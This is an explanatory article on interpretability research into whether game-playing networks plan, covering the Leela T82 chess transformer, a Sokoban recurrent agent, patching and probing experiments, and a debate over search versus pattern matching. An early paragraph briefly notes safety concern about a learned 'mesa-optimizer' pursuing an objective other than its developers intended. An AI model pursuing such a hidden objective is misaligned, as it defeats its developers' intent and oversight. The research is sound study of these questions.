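# Planning and subgoals inside neural networks trained to play games

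## What are these game engines, and what would count as planning inside one?

Neural networks can learn to play chess, Go and puzzle games very well. The strongest programs pair a network with a search, a hand-written procedure that tries out many sequences of moves, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and chooses a move from the results. But the networks also play well without the search. A network run once, on the current position alone, often picks the move that a long search would have found.

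Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, have tried to find out how these networks choose their moves. A network may have stored a very large number of rules of thumb, or it may have learned something like planning, in which it works out future moves while choosing the present one. Most of the evidence comes from two networks, one for chess and one for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in both, researchers have found representations of future moves that affect the present choice. AI safety researchers care partly because a trained system that searches for ways to achieve an objective it represents internally (a "mesa-optimizer") might have learned a different objective from the one its developers intended.

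### Networks, search and self-play

The standard design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and returns two outputs, (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The policy **p** gives a probability to each available move. The value *v* estimates the final result as a number from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The policy network and the value network, as people call them, usually share all but their last few layers, the "heads".

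AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a series of simulated games from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The value network estimates the outcome of the positions the search reaches, and those estimates steer later simulations. The program then plays a move that the simulations visited often. This is external search because programmers wrote the loop, and it uses the actual rules of chess to produce each new position.

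Training ties the search and the network together. The network starts with random parameters, which I'll write θ for the formula below, and the program plays games against itself, choosing both sides' moves by search. For each position it records the search's distribution over moves, **π**, and the eventual result of the game, *z*. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

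The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the middle term penalises a policy that departs from the search's move probabilities, and the last term penalises large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the next round of training. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Chessformer* as distilling the search back into the network.

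So the policy learns to give in one pass an answer that took hundreds of passes and the rules of chess to produce. Either working out a few consequences internally or having a richer set of rules of thumb would help a network match that answer more closely, and the formula rewards both equally.

External search still adds a lot of playing strength. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Leela's policy network had an Elo rating of 2292 when it chose each move in one pass. With 400 search simulations per move, Leela's rating was 2858, high enough to expect about 96% of the points against the version without search. On 10,000 chess puzzles, Leela solved 88.6% without search and 99.6% with it.

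### The chess network

Leela is among the strongest chess engines in the world. Monroe and colleagues report that versions with newer networks beat Stockfish, the usual champion, to win several online tournaments. Most of the interpretability work on Leela uses an older network, T82. It was the strongest network the Leela project officially supported when Jenner, Kapur and colleagues began work on *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

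T82 is a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model processes text as a row of tokens, which are roughly word fragments. T82 treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) at every layer. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Researchers have studied T82 so much in large part because of this layout. If they suspect that the network represents a rook arriving on h4, they can start by examining the activations on h4.

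The original T82 receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that receives only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses the same version and describes its performance as equivalent to the original's. This version carries nothing over from one move to the next, so any computation about the future starts afresh each time.

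According to Jenner and colleagues, T82's developers trained it by supervised learning on search results that an earlier network had produced. It learned to imitate those results and was not rewarded for winning games of its own, so the common description of it as a reinforcement-learned network is only loosely true. The practical difference may be small, because the policy target in AlphaZero's loop is also a search result. Monroe and Chalmers (*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, 2024) trained later Leela-style networks on a fixed collection of old self-play games and saw no loss of quality in early experiments. Still, if T82 looks ahead, it learned to do so by imitating the output of a program that searches.

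### The Sokoban agent

The Sokoban network had no such teacher. In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid of walls and floor and must get every box onto a target square. In the version researchers use, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and can push boxes but not pull them. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case neither the player nor the box moves.

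This last rule can make mistakes permanent. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. The player can never get behind a box in a corner to push it out, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a long wall can slide along the wall but cannot be moved away from it. A mistake may not show for a long time. The player can put the first box on the nearest target, collect the reward, and only later find that it blocks the way for the others.

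*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is a recurrent network, meaning it keeps an internal state from one step to the next. That state has the same grid layout as the puzzle, so here too each square has its own activations. The most studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before every action. It has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than T82.

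The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) learned to play Sokoban directly from reward. It received +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Training made an action more likely when the return that followed was higher than the agent's own value estimate, and less likely when it was lower. The method is "model-free", meaning the agent has no simulator of Sokoban and no part built to predict what a push will do. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

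### Heuristics, look-ahead, search and planning

In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. This sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Researchers in this area count each turn by one player as a move, so the rook move is the third move.

A network could find the knight move by using a heuristic, a rule that maps features of the current position directly to a move. Perhaps knight sacrifices near a boxed-in king usually worked in the training games, so the pattern on the board raises this move's score. The network would not need to represent the rook on h4.

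A network looks ahead when it represents a future move and that representation helps determine its present move. Jenner and colleagues claim that T82 looks ahead in this sense in some positions, along a single line of play. They reserve the word "search" for a network that also compares several lines. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search similarly, as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. Internal search is search that happens within the network, as opposed to hand-written search.

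Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. The agent can predict consequences by any means, whereas older definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the world, which would have excluded a model-free agent. An agent could meet the three conditions without choosing the best of several plans, for example by forming one plan, detecting that it fails and repairing it.

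Evaluation is harder to test than the other two conditions, which Taufeeque and colleagues formally define as a causally represented plan. Their definition has two requirements. First, a simple model *m* should be able to use the network's current internal state *z* to predict the action *a* that the agent will take in a future situation *s*, so that *a* ≈ *m*(*z*, *s*). Second, when researchers alter *z* so that *m* predicts a different action, the agent should take that action instead. A network could meet both requirements without being able to evaluate its plan.

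### Why strong play cannot settle the matter

Guez and colleagues instead judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. The DRC agent did well on each. For instance, when they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They also argued for ignoring the mechanism, because a definition based on it could exclude a network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly.

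Whether an agent really plans or only behaves as if it does may not matter for predicting how well it will play. But Bush and colleagues object that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour in these environments. For example, extra thinking time could improve play without any planning. A network like DRC passes much of its information between neighbouring squares, so extra steps might help just by giving a pattern that spans the whole board time to form, even if the network represents no future actions.

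In a similar case in chess, Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, which searches. With no external search beyond scoring each available move, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues attribute its success on puzzles to good value estimates, because they say it cannot explicitly plan ahead. Jenner and colleagues point out that it resembles T82 in design and strength and may have learned look-ahead or search internally. Its playing record fits both explanations, because a heuristic and a calculation that recommend the same move look identical from outside.

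### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact out of a network's activations. Probes are usually linear. For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the list of activations and *w*ₖ is a learned list of weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. If it succeeds on new positions, the information is present in the activations. But the probe may be solving the problem itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw board, as Bush and colleagues did, or on a copy of the network with random parameters, as Jenner and colleagues did. Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the agent's own movements fairly well with one probe, yet editing the activations to change the probe's output seldom changed the movements.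 A probe can also fail when the information is present, because the network may store it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information held at a particular place inside it, such as one square in one layer. Researchers run the network on the original position and on an altered one, say with a pawn removed. They then rerun the original position, replacing the activations at that place with those from the altered run. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the output depended on information held there. Jenner and colleagues measure this effect in log odds, where a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. Because a crude change to the board disturbs nearly everything, they picked small changes that strongly affected T82's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network's, hoping to isolate whatever the stronger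 network does beyond simple heuristics. Patching shows where important information is held, but not what it is or how the network arrived at it.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers set part of the computation to zero and measure the effect. The part can be as small as a single attention weight from one square to another, which lets them test a specific route for information. But an ablation can hurt the network's play for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so the result means little without a comparison. Jenner and colleagues, for example, also cut connections on randomly chosen squares. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job.

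Steering changes what a network represents and checks whether its behaviour follows. In the simplest version researchers take the direction *w* that a probe has learned for some answer and add it to the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues add only as much as they need. If *h* is the list of activations and α the score they want the probe to give, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* + (*w* / ‖*w*‖²) · max(0, α − *h* · *w*)

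which leaves *h* alone when the score is already high enough. If the agent then pushes a box the way the edited plan says, the representation has some control over the behaviour, which no probe could establish. The dose matters: Taufeeque and colleagues found that a large α could make the agent act at random, while a small one might do nothing. A push in any direction might also disrupt a network enough to change its choice, and for that reason Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, compared their steering of T82 with steering along random directions.

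## Does a chess network represent moves it has not yet played?

In some positions, while T82 is choosing a move, its activations also carry information about the move it will make after the opponent's reply, and its current choice depends on that information. Jenner and colleagues published the first evidence for this, and Sandmann and colleagues replicated it in a study posted in 2025 and revised in 2026.

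T82 scores a move using the square the piece leaves and the one where it lands (its "target square"). Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on those moves' own squares, well before the last layer. If so, tampering with the activations on a future move's square should disrupt the network's choice of its current move.

### The knight sacrifice

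In the puzzle from the previous section, Black has a king on h8 and a pawn on h7, and White's queen covers g8. White's rook on d4 could mate from h4, but White's own knight on f4 blocks its path and Black's pawn shields the king. Moving the knight to g6 clears the rook's path and gives check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file. The rook then mates on h4, and only this later move makes it worth giving up the knight.

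Sandmann and colleagues traced T82's preferences through this puzzle. After each layer, numbered 0 to 14, they removed whatever the later layers would have added and read off the resulting move probabilities. From layer 4 to layer 8, the favourite is a rook move to c4, which attacks Black's queen and reaches a probability of 69%. The correct move, the knight sacrifice, stays below 10% until layer 8. It takes the lead at layer 9 with 15%, rises to 53% by layer 12, and finishes at 71%. These probabilities don't show why the preference changed, since a more elaborate heuristic could also take effect late.

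### Choosing the puzzles

Even strong human players don't calculate ahead in every position, and Jenner and colleagues didn't expect T82 to either, so they wanted positions that are hard to judge from general features. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the free chess website Lichess, which extracts them automatically from people's games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage. The data include each puzzle's principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long.

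To remove easy puzzles, the researchers used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters against T82's 109 million. They discarded any puzzle in which the weak network gave a probability above 10% to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation. They also required T82 to give each of those moves at least 50%, for a practical reason. When T82 solves a puzzle, researchers know which future move to look for, but when it fails, it might be representing any of many wrong lines. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move is predictable only if the reply is.

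About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and say they did not tune them on the results of their experiments. However, the idea of filtering with a weaker network came from early results. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the effects on ordinary tactical puzzles were noisy and often small, and that they became much cleaner once the easy puzzles were removed. Filtering seems a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but it means the percentages that follow apply to a small and unusual set of positions. Jenner has the impression that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, but the team did not test this systematically.

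The filtering also favoured sacrifices. The first and second moves have the same target square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. This is usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved there, as Black does on g6. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are especially hard for the weak network. Nearly all the effects they measured are stronger in these puzzles than in the rest.

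### Making the altered positions

Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to choose the altered position that activation patching needs. They generated a few hundred candidates for a typical puzzle. Each one added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square. Then they kept only the candidates that met three conditions:

- T82 now gives the formerly correct move less than 10%.
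- The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. A larger fall often meant that the move had become bad for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking its target square.
- T82's value estimate (its probability of winning minus its probability of losing) does not rise by more than 0.1. A rise often meant that the change had created some other excellent move, for example by leaving the enemy queen free to take.

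From those that passed, they picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, between h4 and the black king. A piece there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works, but the weak network's move probabilities barely change.

### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues then patched one square at a time, in one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. In the knight puzzle, the largest drop in an early layer came from patching h6, the altered square. In the middle layers it came from h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers from g6, where the knight lands on the current move.

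The first and last of these follow from T82's design. The two inputs differ only on h6, so at first h6 holds the entire difference, and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. But the design gives no reason to expect h4 in particular to matter. That square is empty in both positions, so its activations can differ only because the network has moved information there from other squares, and the network's choice of the knight move depends on that information.

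The same sequence appears in the averages over the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded that square, the altered square and the first move's target, then found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Those maxima averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the best of 61 squares in each puzzle, while the third move's target was chosen in advance.

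If *p* is the probability of the correct move, its log odds are

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

At 50% the two outcomes are equally likely, so the ratio is 1 and the log odds are 0. Taking away 1.88 leaves −1.88. To turn this back into a probability, compute

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13

A fall of 1.88 in log odds takes a move from 50% to about 13%, while a fall of 0.55 would take it to 37%. The drop in percentage points also depends on where the move starts. A fall of 1.88 would take a move from 90% to about 58%, and T82 would still choose it.

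The effects also varied widely around the average of 1.88. In *38.3*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that the effects were large where they appeared, but that some puzzles showed practically none. The team examined some of those puzzles by hand and thought they could explain why, though Jenner admitted that this might not convince readers.

Patching the target square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply, had little effect, even when it differed from the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. They had selected puzzles with obvious replies, which may need little computation. Hiding the opponent's best reply also might not give the network any reason to lower the first move's score. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* also found no significant direct effect from the second move's square,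 although probes could recover some information about that move. The squares that pieces leave also matter little, and nobody has explained why.

So T82 uses information it holds at h4 when it chooses the knight move. But a network that matched stored tactical patterns would also need to check whether the rook can use h4.

### An attention head that links the two moves

The information on h4 can affect the knight move's score only if an attention head carries it to g6. Each head gives a weight to every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), and that weight determines how much information passes from one square to the other.

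Jenner and colleagues patched the outputs of T82's 360 attention heads one by one. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. Its attention weight carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights.

They then set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in T82 (15 × 24 × 4,096). This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. The head's position in the network is consistent with this, because the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the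 first move's square dominates after layer 12.

In most puzzles, removing this weight did less damage, so L12H12 can't be the only route. The head also seems to specialise in sacrifices. In puzzles where the first and second moves have different target squares, the result reversed, and zeroing the 4,095 other weights did more harm than zeroing this one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do a different job there. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* sorted the same puzzles by where the moves land. Patching L12H12 had its largest effect, an average fall of 0.73, when the first two moves landed on the same square and the third landed elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three moves landed on one square, two heads in layer 11 stood out instead. In two groups of puzzles where the reply landed away from the first move's square, no single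 head had a strong effect.

### Heads that follow the pieces

L12H12 may carry information about the rook on h4, but the network would also need to compute what a rook on h4 could do. Jenner and colleagues found heads that could help with this, whose weights closely follow the legal moves of one kind of piece. In a "knight head", for instance, a square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. They inspected examples and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the network. They found only a few possible queen heads and suspect that T82 handles queens by combining the rook and bishop heads. They left out kings, which rarely made the first move in their puzzles, and pawns, which capture differently from how they move.

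If these heads help compute the consequences of a future move, then blocking them at that move's target square should make the network perform worse. Jenner and colleagues tested this on the heads for whichever piece makes the third move. If it was a rook, they zeroed every weight in the rook heads that carried information out of the square where the rook would land, except the link to the square it comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the rook heads' connections out of h4, except the one to d4. The experiment used only puzzles with a principal variation longer than three moves, so that the third move has consequences to work out.

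The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connections in the heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a randomly chosen square, had little effect. The damage therefore depends on both the piece and the square, which suggests that the network represents that piece on that square. The 60% isn't comparable with L12H12's 10%, because this ablation removes many connections in more than 20 heads, while the L12H12 ablation removes one number.

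The heads probably do more than look-ahead. Any chess player, human or machine, needs to work out which pieces attack which squares on the current board, and a rook head is well suited to that. Jenner and colleagues expect these heads to do many such simpler jobs, but they claim that T82 also uses them for pieces that have not moved yet.

### Reading the third move out of the activations

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to test whether the activations specify the third move. They modeled the probe on the attention head L12H12. An attention head sets its weights partly by comparing the activations on two squares, and the probe makes the same kind of comparison with its own matrices.

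Call the first move's target square *t*₁ and the third move's *t*₃, and let *h*(*y*) be the activations on square *y* after some layer. The probe's probability that the third move lands on *y* is

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of [ *h*(*y*)ᵀ *U*ᵀ *V* *h*(*t*₁) + *c* ]

*U* and *V* are learned matrices that each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers, and *c* is a learned constant. Multiplying the two short lists together gives each candidate square a score, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares the activations on g6 with those on every square of the board and should give the highest score to h4. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares. A second probe of the same form starts from the predicted target square and predicts where the piece comes from, here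 d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose with depth. After layer 12, the probe picked the right target square for the third move 92% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters was right 15% of the time. That is still better than guessing among 64 squares, which would be right less than 2% of the time, presumably because the random network preserves some information about where the pieces are. The difference between 15% and 92% must come from what T82 learned.

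That result depends on using puzzles selected to have one best line and a predictable reply. Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret, because it is correlational. The patching and ablation experiments show that T82 uses the information, but they need interpretation before they can support any conclusion about look-ahead. The case for look-ahead depends on both kinds of evidence pointing to the same squares.

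An experiment that combined them would give even stronger evidence. Researchers could use the probe's directions to edit T82's representation of the third move and see whether T82 changes its first move to match. Jenner said subtracting the probe's direction often spoils T82's play, but other changes to the activations do about as much harm. The team had no result in which adding a direction made the network choose a different move.

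Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main experiments on 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves. They used slightly different cut-offs, requiring the weak network to give the first move less than 5% and the reply more than 70%. They also used the original T82 instead of the version fine-tuned to receive only the current board. The third move's square and L12H12 again had unusually large effects, and the probe reached 90%, so the findings are not a side effect of fine-tuning. The replication is not fully independent, because they built on the earlier team's code and filtered puzzles with the same weak network. They also ran the tests on puzzles that T82 gets wrong and found similar patterns.

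### The value estimate

The first version of Jenner and colleagues' paper, in June 2024, covered only the policy network. The NeurIPS version later that year repeats the interventions on the value network, measuring the log odds of a win instead of the log odds of the correct move, and finds similar results. Ablating L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49 on average, about the same as its effect on the policy. Another head, L14H3, also has a large effect on the value estimate, but it did not stand out in the policy experiments.

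Jenner and colleagues expected this agreement because the policy and value heads are small and share nearly all of the network, so it is weak as independent confirmation. But it does mean that information about the third move affects both T82's estimate of who is winning and its choice of move.

The team also used the value estimate in a small unpublished test, which Jenner described to Filan. In a few positions where two different first moves each led to mate, T82's estimate stayed high when the team interfered with one of the moves. When they interfered with both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as it should if either mate is enough to win. But the team had no easy way to find many such positions, and a handful set up by hand can't support a general claim. The published experiments all follow a single line of play.

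Jenner told Filan that the experiments also do not distinguish between two ways T82 might look ahead. It might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook mate, and work back to a first move that makes it possible. Or it might consider candidate first moves and use good follow-ups to evaluate each one.

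## Is the chess network searching, or matching a large store of patterns?

The published experiments by Jenner and colleagues follow one line of play at a time, so they don't show whether T82 also compares several lines, as a search would. A simpler process, matching stored patterns, could produce the same results, because a stored pattern can include the square a rook will need two moves later.

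### Looking further ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz tested longer lines. The puzzles included Jenner's with five-move solutions and about 2,200 others with seven-move solutions, in which the player moves four times and the opponent three.

In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square made T82 less likely to choose the correct first move. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect that varied a lot between groups. Probes were also less accurate the further ahead they had to predict. In puzzles where every later move lands on a new square, the probe for the seventh move was only slightly more accurate on T82 than on a network with random parameters. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of T82's look-ahead.

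How much a future move matters depends heavily on where the pieces land. For move 5, the effect was strongest when the opponent's move 4 landed on the same square as the player's move 3, usually by capturing the piece there, and move 5 landed somewhere else. The effect was moderate when all three moves landed on different squares. It almost disappeared when move 5 landed on the same square as move 4, as in a recapture. Cruz found that the three cases ranked the same way for move 3, and partly so for move 7.

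Attention head L12H12 also roughly follows this rule. In some five-move puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square, and in others to the third move's square. It matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, has a similar role, mostly in puzzles that don't end in checkmate.

This is some evidence that T82 doesn't rely on separate memorised tricks. If the same head responds to the same arrangement of squares at moves 1–2–3 and at moves 3–4–5, T82 has probably learned something it can reuse at different distances. But Cruz worked out the rule from the same puzzles that support it, and some groups of puzzles don't fit it. In one group, the rule predicts that the head carries information mainly from the fifth move's square, but it carried information mainly from the third's. A reusable mechanism could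 also be a pattern detector, so this result doesn't settle whether T82 searches.

### Two lines at once

To test whether T82 represents rival lines, Cruz needed positions in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. Within each line, T82 also had to give at least 70% each to the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. One line had to be the puzzle's solution, which could not be a checkmate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that Cruz could use patching to tell the lines apart. Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles qualified. The groups in the main patching results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

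In a choice between the two lines, A and B, patching the square where B's first move lands made T82 more likely to choose A, as expected. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect, and patching the square of A's third move often made B more likely. The follow-ups to both moves therefore affect the choice between them. L12H12 also seemed to handle the lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to that line's first move.

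So T82 can have two lines in play at once, at least in these rare positions. Whether it compares them is harder to say. The move probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that weakens B will strengthen A. Suppose both moves start at 50% and patching lowers the raw score of B's first move by 0.5. The probability of A becomes

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

even if no earlier part of the network ever weighed A against B. Two independent pattern detectors, one for each move, could produce the same result. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot determine whether T82 is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

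### The case for patterns

On the forum LessWrong, p.b. (2024) had already argued for pattern matching in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In this view, Jenner's results are just what a network would produce if it had learned "multi-move patterns", whose conditions include what the pieces will be able to do later. For the knight sacrifice, the pattern might be a black king on h8, a white queen or bishop covering g8, and a white rook or queen ready to reach the h-file. When all of these conditions hold, moving the knight to g6 is often good.

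A network that uses this pattern might check the rook's route, store the answer on h4 and use an attention head to move it to g6. Patching and probing would then give the same results that Jenner's team found, even though the network never worked through the sequence.

For p.b., the important difference is how well each method handles new combinations. An algorithm that follows the moves can handle a combination that is new to it, while a pattern matcher must be trained on many versions of a combination to learn all the conditions under which that combination works.

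To test this, p.b. compared the two outputs of Leela's network, its choice of move and its estimate of the winning chances. If the network picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, the estimate should be high. If it picks the move by matching a pattern, the estimate could stay low. The test positions came from 193,704 problems published by the Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composed problems look unlike positions from real games, and composers usually design them to be hard to guess. After p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the rest with Stockfish, 54,424 were left. In many of these, White wins easily and the difficulty is to win quickly, which Leela never learned to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move. In 1,274 of those, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves.

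Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them, but in other respects it didn't behave like a player who calculates:

- It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates take more calculation.
- On the mates it solved, its average winning probability was about 40%, however long the mate was. On those it missed, the average was about 30%.
- When White was far behind in material, the average winning probability fell to around zero, even on problems where the network had picked the winning move.

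The last result is hard to explain if the network has found the mate, because a forced mate wins no matter how many pieces White has lost. p.b. accepted that Leela might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead, but thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its skill.

Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for the network. It may have picked the right first move because the move looked natural, without computing why it worked. For this reason, his team had excluded puzzles whose first move a much weaker network could find. p.b. had considered the same filter, but expected readers to object that it just selected problems that small networks are bad at. Without the filter, the composed problems can't show much about the positions where Jenner's team found look-ahead. In those positions, T82's value estimate did depend on the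 third move.

Jenner and p.b. disagree less about Leela as a whole. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, but he objects to the phrase "ruled out" because p.b.'s chess problems are also a narrow and unusual set.

### A boundary or a continuum

In an earlier exchange, Jenner had questioned whether patterns and look-ahead are separate. Suppose a network has learned the knight sacrifice for exactly these squares. With a little generalisation, it could use the same mechanism for the mirror image, where the king is on a8 and White covers b8. With more generalisation, it could treat the h7 pawn as "effectively pinned", because capturing on g6 would open the h-file to the rook. The pawn therefore doesn't really protect g6, and the network could find captures there by pieces other than the knight. Jenner thinks such steps could lead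 all the way from simple patterns to very general algorithms. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and expects it to use most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

p.b. answered with a change to the puzzle. Suppose Black has a bishop on d2. Once the knight has left f4, the bishop can meet the rook's check by dropping back to h6, so the sacrifice fails. Leela surely has some general way to compute where a bishop can go. But if no training game had ever shown a piece blocking this mate, a pattern matcher would have no reason to connect the bishop's reach with the knight's move. A network that looked ahead would consider the position after the rook's check and find the block.

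Jenner saw this as a matter of degree too. A network trained on one example of a bishop blocking a rook's mate on h4 might still fail when the rook mates on h3. Or it might handle any rook mate on the h-file, rook mates anywhere, or even a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. To p.b., these were all patterns, some broader than others. Strong players know many such patterns too, and p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, after checking the conditions but without calculating. Calculation is slower and takes effort, but it can find deep combinations that nobody has seen before.

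Part of this dispute is about definitions. A pattern that depends on the rook's arrival on h4 comes close to meeting Jenner's definition of look-ahead. p.b.'s objection is therefore stronger against the claim that T82 *searches*, which Jenner's team did not make. The ablation of the piece-specific heads also counts against the simplest kind of pattern, because it suggests that T82 uses what the rook could do from h4 as well as the fact that it can get there.

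### What would separate the two readings

p.b. proposed a way to test the difference by controlling what a network learns. Train one network to do two things: choose the best move, and predict whether the position contains a forced mate. Pick one tactical theme and remove it from the training data for the mate prediction, but leave it in the data for choosing moves. The network will still learn to play that combination. If it relies on patterns, it shouldn't predict the mate, because it has never seen the theme labelled as one. If it looks ahead, it can use the moves it has learned, reach the final position internally and recognise the mate.

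A clear failure would be strong evidence against general look-ahead, but a success would be harder to interpret. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the theme was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad theme, such as every mate on the back rank. If the two outputs are small heads on a shared body, the mate prediction could draw on features the network had learned for choosing moves. The researchers would need to vary the breadth of the theme and how much computation the two outputs share.

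p.b. also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one of the kings mated. A general look-ahead procedure should transfer well to these, while most of the patterns from ordinary chess would be useless. Jenner guessed that Leela would learn helpmates faster than a new network, but mainly because of things closer to pattern recognition, so this result might not settle the matter either.

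### Shuffling the back rank

Researchers have run a cruder test of generalisation on other chess networks using Chess960, which keeps the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 starting positions. This makes memorised openings useless and many positions unfamiliar.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their transformers on 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations, not through self-play. They used their smallest network, which has 9 million parameters, for the Chess960 test. Against bots on Lichess, it was rated 2054 in standard blitz but only 1539 in Chess960. Ratings for different variants aren't on quite the same scale, but a 515-point gap is too large to dismiss.

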